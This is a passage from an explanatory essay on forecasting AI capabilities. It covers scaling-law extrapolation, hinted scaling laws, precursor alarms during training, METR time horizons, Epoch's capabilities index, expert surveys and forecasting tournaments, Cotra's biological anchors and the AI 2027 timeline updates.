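They also tried the method on a harder case, where they couldn't check the prediction. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, even at 70 billion parameters. They predicted that a larger Llama 2 would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They doubted that the method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method would also be an uncomfortable way to study a dangerous ability, because it involves training a model to have that ability.

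Two years later, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead of training the model on the task. They showed models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored near zero without help. A bigger hint also had much the same effect as a bigger model. In its simplest form, their law is

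accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or computing power and H is the amount of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fitted it to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

Across GSM8K and two harder tests, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary curve. One ordinary curve, fitted to two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100%. That model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. In another experiment, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model chose. With this kind of help, models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less were enough to predict a large model's GSM8K score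 of 25.9% to within 3 points.

This is a big improvement, because it combines the reach of the GPT-4 forecast with an ability that the small models barely had. But the researchers were predicting results that already existed, and only one of their five model families was designed for comparing models of different sizes. Luck in training also mattered. When they used the original models, mostly one per size, instead of averaging over several, the mean error in the experiment with the stronger model rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also requires a good solution to each problem, and these become harder to find as models approach the limit of what people can solve.

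### Watching a model while it trains

A curve fitted to the results of small models predicts how a typical large model will perform. But Baherwani and colleagues found that whether and when a particular model learns a skill depends partly on chance. A developer halfway through an expensive training run would rather have a prediction for that run.

One approach is to extrapolate from the model's scores so far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned from the training histories of public models. Given a new model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) used half-trained models' scores on simple tests to predict how they would perform as agents after further training. The predictions tracked the results for later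 copies from the same run, but the models were designed to run on personal devices.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked instead for a change inside the model that comes before the ability. As in the Pythia experiments, the ability was copying a pattern from earlier in the text. Two attention heads do the copying, and the one that finds the previous token develops first, as Kendiukhov explains, so it might give warning of the ability.

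Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simple rule raised an alarm when the first layer's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. The order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be an exact match. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training before a model learned to copy. A rule based on falling loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the change was already happening.

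The models didn't differ much in timing, so always guessing step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The alarm was still clearly better. Howe used half the models to set a forecast window of about 300 steps, which contained the right answer for all 15 of the others. With the window fixed in advance, it also worked for 19 of 20 new models that had a different design or learned a different language.

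To test the simple rule for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability. The rule raised none in ten runs on text without repeated patterns, which gave the models nothing to learn copying from. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. There, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible.

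The solution was a new rule that raised an alarm only if the same check found both the internal change and some early improvement in copying. It gave no false alarms in either language, and in the harder one it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The length of the warning also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Halving it made the gap between alarm and ability 2.3 times longer. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. This worked for all five models in a new test.

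This is good evidence that an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. But it covers one simple ability in small models, and researchers already knew its precursor. Howe found the same order of events in public models from three families, none with more than about a billion parameters. Nobody knows of a similar precursor for most of the worrying abilities. A company training one enormous model also has no copies that can't learn the ability, so it can't easily measure how often its alarm would be wrong.

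### Abilities that nobody has listed

The methods differ in how far ahead they can see, but all of them need somebody to prepare for a particular ability:

| Method | What it needs for each ability | How far ahead it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| A curve through small models' scores | A test that small models sometimes pass | About 1,000 times the computing power |
| Common ability axes | Weaker models' scores on the test | Stronger models that already exist |
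| Fine-tuning | A test and training examples | About 2 to 4 times the computing power |
| Hints | A test with worked solutions | About 1,000 times the computing power |
| An internal precursor | A test and a known earlier change in the model | About 15% of the training so far |

So none of them can predict an ability that nobody thought to test. Even with a better curve, the developers of AI Dungeon would have had no reason to forecast how well their fantasy game would discuss other subjects.

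Common axes don't avoid this problem. One axis explains nearly 80% of the differences between models, and unlisted abilities may well follow it too. A forecaster who expects a model to be much better in general should therefore also expect it to do some things that nobody has listed. But the forecaster can't tell from the axis what those things are or how far along it each one begins. To find where a given ability begins, Ruan and colleagues had to fit a curve to scores on a test of it.

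Developers should write more tests, but some abilities are hard to test even after someone has named them. Research judgement is probably the most important of these for an end game. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves. A forecaster couldn't extrapolate a trend from a hundred useless designs by small models unless someone could score how close each came to being useful.

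## Extending measured trends

A forecaster can also measure each new model's overall capability, rather than particular abilities, and extend the trend. The best-known example is METR's graph of time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have endlessly shared screenshots of the graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Whether the graph supports that prediction depends on how METR makes it.

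### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program could score. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

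METR hired skilled people to do the tasks against the clock and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It used the geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. AI agents then tried each task several times. For every model, METR fitted a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task that takes people a time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half. Turning the formula round gives the length of task that a model completes with any other probability p:

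t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The last step was to plot h against release date for 13 models from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. So the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential curve.

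### What success half the time means

The highest horizon METR has reported for a public model, 27 hours, describes how long the task would take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the figure does not mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because people or models could split them up and work on them separately.

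In the 2025 paper, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 27-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

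The top and bottom rows are the least reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and METR's original set had no tasks close to a month long. But the table shows that a horizon is one point in a gradual decline in success rate as tasks get longer. A model can still complete some tasks longer than 27 hours and fail at some that take an hour.

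The 50% success rate also averages over both different tasks and repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks a second attempt doesn't help, and a user who wants to rely on the model has to know which kind of task they have. METR can tell immediately whether an attempt succeeded because it uses a scoring program, but most work has no such program.

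The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. If the same ratio applied throughout, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the project about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. That is still a substantial task to delegate, but it would take a morning or an afternoon rather than most of a week.

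### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its longest task took about 30 hours. In the update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. They were weaker at work that needed judgement, such as designing evaluations, but were improving at that too.

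A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and one every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Getting from 27 hours to a 167-hour working month takes

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

which is about 9.5 months at the new pace and 18 at the old one. Counting from the update, models would reach a month in September 2027 or around June 2028. Kwa and colleagues had extended their line to the same point and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if progress slowed to the old pace tomorrow, the month would arrive before the earliest of those dates.

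The reason is that the old trend had already failed. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every seven months gives just under seven hours by November 2026 and 27 hours only at the start of 2028. An extrapolation that seemed fast in 2025 was therefore about 14 months too slow. A time-horizon forecast by Ajeya Cotra also missed.

By August 2025 there were signs that the doubling time was getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 up to then. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. But when METR (2026) recalculated the whole trend in January with a larger set of tasks, it still got 196 days, because the data included the slower years before 2024. The estimate depends more on how many years of history a forecaster includes than on almost anything in the statistics.

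The individual horizons are very uncertain. In a note on its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the selection of tasks alone could shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the few public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Better results on easy tasks can also lower a horizon. When METR counted Opus as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had failed some, its horizon fell to nine hours. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

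The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the best horizon is really 12 hours instead of 27, models would reach a horizon of one working month about four months later at the current pace, whereas a return to the seven-month doubling time would delay it by nine months. The slope itself could be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but the data needed to check this are not public.

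### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's line is mostly about software. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The research group Epoch AI calculates it from a formula that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the scores of roughly 200 models on 50 benchmarks, with many scores missing. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

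Epoch's scale has no natural zero. GPT-5 is currently set at 150, and in an earlier version it was at 2.7. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, held by GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate five points equals about four months of progress.

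In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a scale built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the forecast for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This method favours curves that predict new results well over those that only fit past data.

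Three of the four measures had accelerated. On those three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

Predictions of where AI development will end up depend heavily on which accelerating curve is right. Two straight lines would mean that developers found a better method in 2024 and have progressed at a faster but steady rate since, while a hyperbola would mean that progress feeds on itself. Epoch found that several upward-bending curves fit about as well as the two lines, so its test is good evidence that the trend changed but doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

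The acceleration also appeared in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also tests programming, but Epoch suggests its tight limits are unlike anything developers have trained for. The weak results METR found on judgement fit the same pattern.

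### Tasks that are too tidy

METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and don't require asking colleagues for clarification. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both.

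If that pattern holds more widely, messiness shortens horizons by a fixed factor, which only delays an exponential trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between estimated and real horizons is huge and growing. He compared horizons estimated from each model's score on the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own research work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while Naam's figures for real work come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

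The 26.7-hour figure is not METR's measurement, and it looks too high. METR's top result in November was about the same, but at 50% success. If the old ratio of five between the 50% and 80% figures still holds, that implies a little over five hours at 80%, still about 27 times OpenAI's figure. So Naam overstates the gap somewhat, but most of it remains after this correction.

A fixed gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at the current pace it would push back the projected date of an end game by 18 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem for the trend, because the delay would keep growing. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an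 objection Naam also discusses. Still, a few more quarters of this data would be more useful than another benchmark.

Open-ended tests are the other way to find out. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

### When the tests run out

Longer tests require more human labor because people have to complete the tasks first. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, and barely half of the attempts in the largest group succeeded. If METR wanted two successful attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks, it would need 100 months of skilled work, plus the time spent on failed attempts. Each attempt would also take at least a month, during which the horizon would grow by about a fifth.

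An expert can estimate the time instead, as happened for 29% of the tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian studied. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the real time. Errors this large matter most for the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high. The best models therefore get credit for harder work than they did. METR's tentative correction lowers their horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

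An index partly avoids the problem, because new benchmarks can replace old ones as models approach the maximum score. But models quickly approach the maximum on new benchmarks too, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, and once every leading model is near the top, the scores can't show which is better or by how much.

Human hours may also stop making sense as a unit, because a scale based on how long people take to finish a task can't measure tasks those people could never finish. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, so no human time exists for it. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

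### A ruler without equal units

A more basic objection, from Lewis, is that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Each extra degree is the same amount of warming, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is heating up faster than before. A higher score on an AI test is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

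The choice of σ determines the size of each step in the Epoch index. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. The problem is easier to see with time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability in equal units, this one update would have added more ability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

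Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a problem rises exponentially as the problem gets steadily harder. Someone can recall an answer from the times tables in a moment, while a doctoral exam question might take weeks. If human working time behaves like this, a model that improves by the same amount every month will show an exponentially growing time horizon. METR's data fit this idea. Each additional 6% of the tasks that models complete corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential when METR converts it to hours. The exponential growth would then come more from measuring tasks in human working time than from how the models improve.

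Nguyen and Fithian found that equal gains on METR's scale don't reflect equal increases in difficulty. They used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's graph shows both as a tenfold gain.

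The objection also applies to the acceleration of 2024. Benchmarks released from then on concentrated on coding, mathematics and reasoning, and Lewis estimates that they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. The index could therefore bend upwards only because the tests had shifted towards what the new models did best. METR's original set has a similar change, from tasks of under a minute to longer ones, and its line bends at about that point. Epoch took the agreement between the two measures as support for the acceleration. Lewis thinks they may share the same fault, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is consistent with either account. The acceleration since 2024 is harder to attribute to the change in METR's original tasks, which models had already passed, but METR's new tasks introduce another.

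Lewis's argument undermines the inference from a steep curve to the claim that AI is becoming ten times as capable every year, or that its abilities are exploding. But a forecaster doesn't need equal units of ability to predict when models will complete tasks that take people a month, because task length is measured in hours and redrawing the graph on a different scale doesn't change the predicted date. The conditions of the power-tool view also depend on thresholds, such as whether a person still improves the result, and applying a threshold requires only that we can rank levels of ability.

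Lewis finds economic measures the least bad, because everyone knows why a doubling of unemployment matters. They are a reasonable way to judge AI's effects on society, but employment figures would give little warning of an end game that starts inside an AI company.

### When trends break

Even a perfectly measured trend might not continue. The shift to reasoning models shows that a new method can speed up progress with little notice. Progress could slow again if developers have been gaining speed by moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, because they can't keep increasing its share forever. AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this kind of acceleration.

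History gives a rough idea of how often technology improves in sudden jumps. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps and measured each by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, after centuries of slow improvement. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure, and 53 more that were smaller or less certain.

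About a third of the 38 trends it examined had at least one of the large jumps. That share doesn't represent typical technologies, because the researchers had looked for trends that jumped. Averaged over the trends' long histories, there was about one large jump per trend every thousand years. Taken at face value, that rate gives a single measure of AI a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year. Among 50 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one such jump in a given year is about 5%. A reasonable starting assumption is that a given trend won't jump a century ahead next year.

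But measuring jumps in years of earlier progress works better for ships and bridges than for AI. Even the smaller discontinuities AI Impacts counted had to equal at least ten years of earlier progress. At a doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion, a jump so large it is hardly worth discussing. A one-year jump would take the best horizon from 27 hours to about 270, well past a working month, in a single release. That would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, yet governments and companies would have no time to prepare for it.

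## Asking experts: surveys, tournaments, models and scenarios

People in the field might know things that a trend line leaves out, such as a training method known to only one laboratory or a chip shortage that suppliers already expect. But nobody can check a feeling that something big is close, so researchers have found several ways to turn expert opinion into dates and probabilities. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to score.

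### Surveys and interviews

AI Impacts, the group that looked for jumps in the history of technology, also runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Each researcher estimates either the probability that a milestone will be reached by certain years or the years by which that probability will reach certain levels. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, it was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was the main news in the year between the two surveys.

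Changing the question moves the date much further. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured work on a screen when asked about tasks and jobs like nursing when asked about occupations. The date for occupations had also moved closer, from 2164 in the previous year's survey. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when machines will reach these abilities.

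Interviews produce fewer numbers but show more of the experts' reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster while people still oversee everything, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. By that last stage AI is no longer a power tool. One professor said that by the end "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people. The interviewees disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and academics were more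 sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

Twenty out of 25 is weak evidence of a consensus, because Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to spend up to an hour on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than those who didn't. Seven of the 25 came from a search for papers on the subject, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The path they described is more informative than the share who were worried. Twenty also gave a clear view on whether companies would keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and ten of them expected this. If those ten are right, outside forecasters will have the least evidence when they most need it.

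### Forecasting a gold medal

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score participants' predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

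The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard competition for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known researchers on the dangers of AI, were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

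The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. For the medal, o is 1:

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
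| Yudkowsky | 16% or more | 0.71 or less |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 0.25 |

The coin wins, which is a good reason not to judge anyone on one question. Over many questions the score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is lowest when p equals q. But the Brier score is poor at telling small probabilities apart. Someone who had given the medal a 0.1% chance would have scored 0.998, barely worse than the superforecasters, although they had thought it 23 times less likely.

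Comparing the probabilities directly is more useful for surprises. Yudkowsky gave the medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who trusted them equally before should now trust Yudkowsky's view of AI about twice as much as Christiano's, at least on this kind of question. This is real evidence, but the results of two or three more questions could easily reverse Yudkowsky's advantage.

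Three of the other settled questions were about AI benchmarks, and participants underestimated progress on each. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. A single mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all four results, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. The participants overestimated carbon capture, expecting machines to be taking 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they really were, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on that question.

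Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did no better than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend, and even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. These simple rules did well largely because most of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

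The institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that asked them how AI would affect AI research. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later round, in which panellists forecast METR's time horizon and, for the first time, revisited a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking the same people the same question twice should separate changes of mind from changes in who replies.

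The panel has had trouble with wording too. One question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would eventually judge AI's progress, but the institute first reported the answers as the panellists' own probabilities. After readers pointed this out, it revised the report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

### Starting from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, often called "biological anchors", broke one big guess into several smaller ones. It asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In simplified form, the computing power needed in year t is

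needed(t) = R / (1 + g)^t

and the computing power available is

affordable(t) = spending(t) × computing power per dollar(t)

R is the computation needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and g is how much more efficient the methods become each year. Transformative AI becomes possible when the computation available for training exceeds the amount needed. Nobody knew R, so Cotra used a range of comparisons with biology, from the computation a human brain does while growing up to all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

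Scott Alexander later reviewed Cotra's report, and a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes his verdict. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, so she more or less foresaw the enormous construction of data centres. But she assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Her number came mostly from one study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

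After five years, the same result needs 3.7 times less computing power at a rate of 30% a year, and 243 times less at 200%. The difference in rate alone made the 2025 requirement about 65 times lower than the report implied.

This kind of failure is more useful than a survey's because anyone can see which guess was wrong and replace it, whereas nobody can tell what went wrong in a survey median of 2060. But correcting g does not test R, the amount of computation transformative AI requires. Nobody has yet measured R, and if the starting guess for it is bad, a model can be far off even when it is right about chips, money and efficiency.

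### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

A scenario goes further by laying out a specific story. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI agents take over AI research. Its title slightly misrepresents what its authors believed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year.

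*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that the world was only about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025. The AI 2027 team later put progress at 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that this average came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. The team's own estimate of uplift, meaning how much AI was speeding up AI research, was only 17% of what it had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was about 80% of the predicted level and later overtook the scenario. The scenario had therefore been more accurate about things that are easy to measure than about uplift, which drives its plot.

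The authors' dates also moved back and forth. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* records that one team member's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported an earlier date for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change, and the group felt somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

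Less than three months later, on 10 November, the group made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

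All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They reached the first date by several routes:

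| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra help from each point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

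The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these routes start from figures about one company. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, and any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised METR. If the truth is near the bottom of that range, most of the dates should move back together.

The earliest date has another weakness. Running a model thousands of times and keeping the runs that match the present is a reasonable technique, but here the surviving runs came from a part of the model that its makers had considered very unlikely. The model may have had the wrong structure, not just the wrong numbers, in which case those runs match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, its dates came out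 later than February. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned of possible errors.

Even so, this is the most worrying forecast in the section. It is also unusually easy to check, because people inside the companies, at least, should know by the end of 2027 whether it was right.

### Too fast and too slow

People have long predicted human-level AI. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He said it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. That forecast was wrong, as was the 2016 forecast about radiologists.

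Some recent forecasts also predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among the forecasts it has settled, and all four misses were too optimistic about AI. They include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. But the website collects the most prominent public predictions, and predictions of moderate progress don't usually get much attention.

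In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, looked at a broader group over 18 months and found the opposite. Superforecasters expected the slowest progress. The public and, to a lesser extent, AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months' time tended to arrive in six to 18 months. When he wrote in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, he was accused of believing company hype, but his own forecasts for the end of 2026 turned out too low.

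Dario Amodei's forecast about code shows how both accounts can be right. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September at the latest. It wasn't, so the Ledger counts the forecast as a miss. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure for the share of its own code written by AI was 80% in July 2026. That came late and covers only one company, but it is much closer to Amodei's forecast than to the view that the forecast was nonsense. The share of code is also a poor guide to usefulness. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when Claude was probably already writing most of the company's code.

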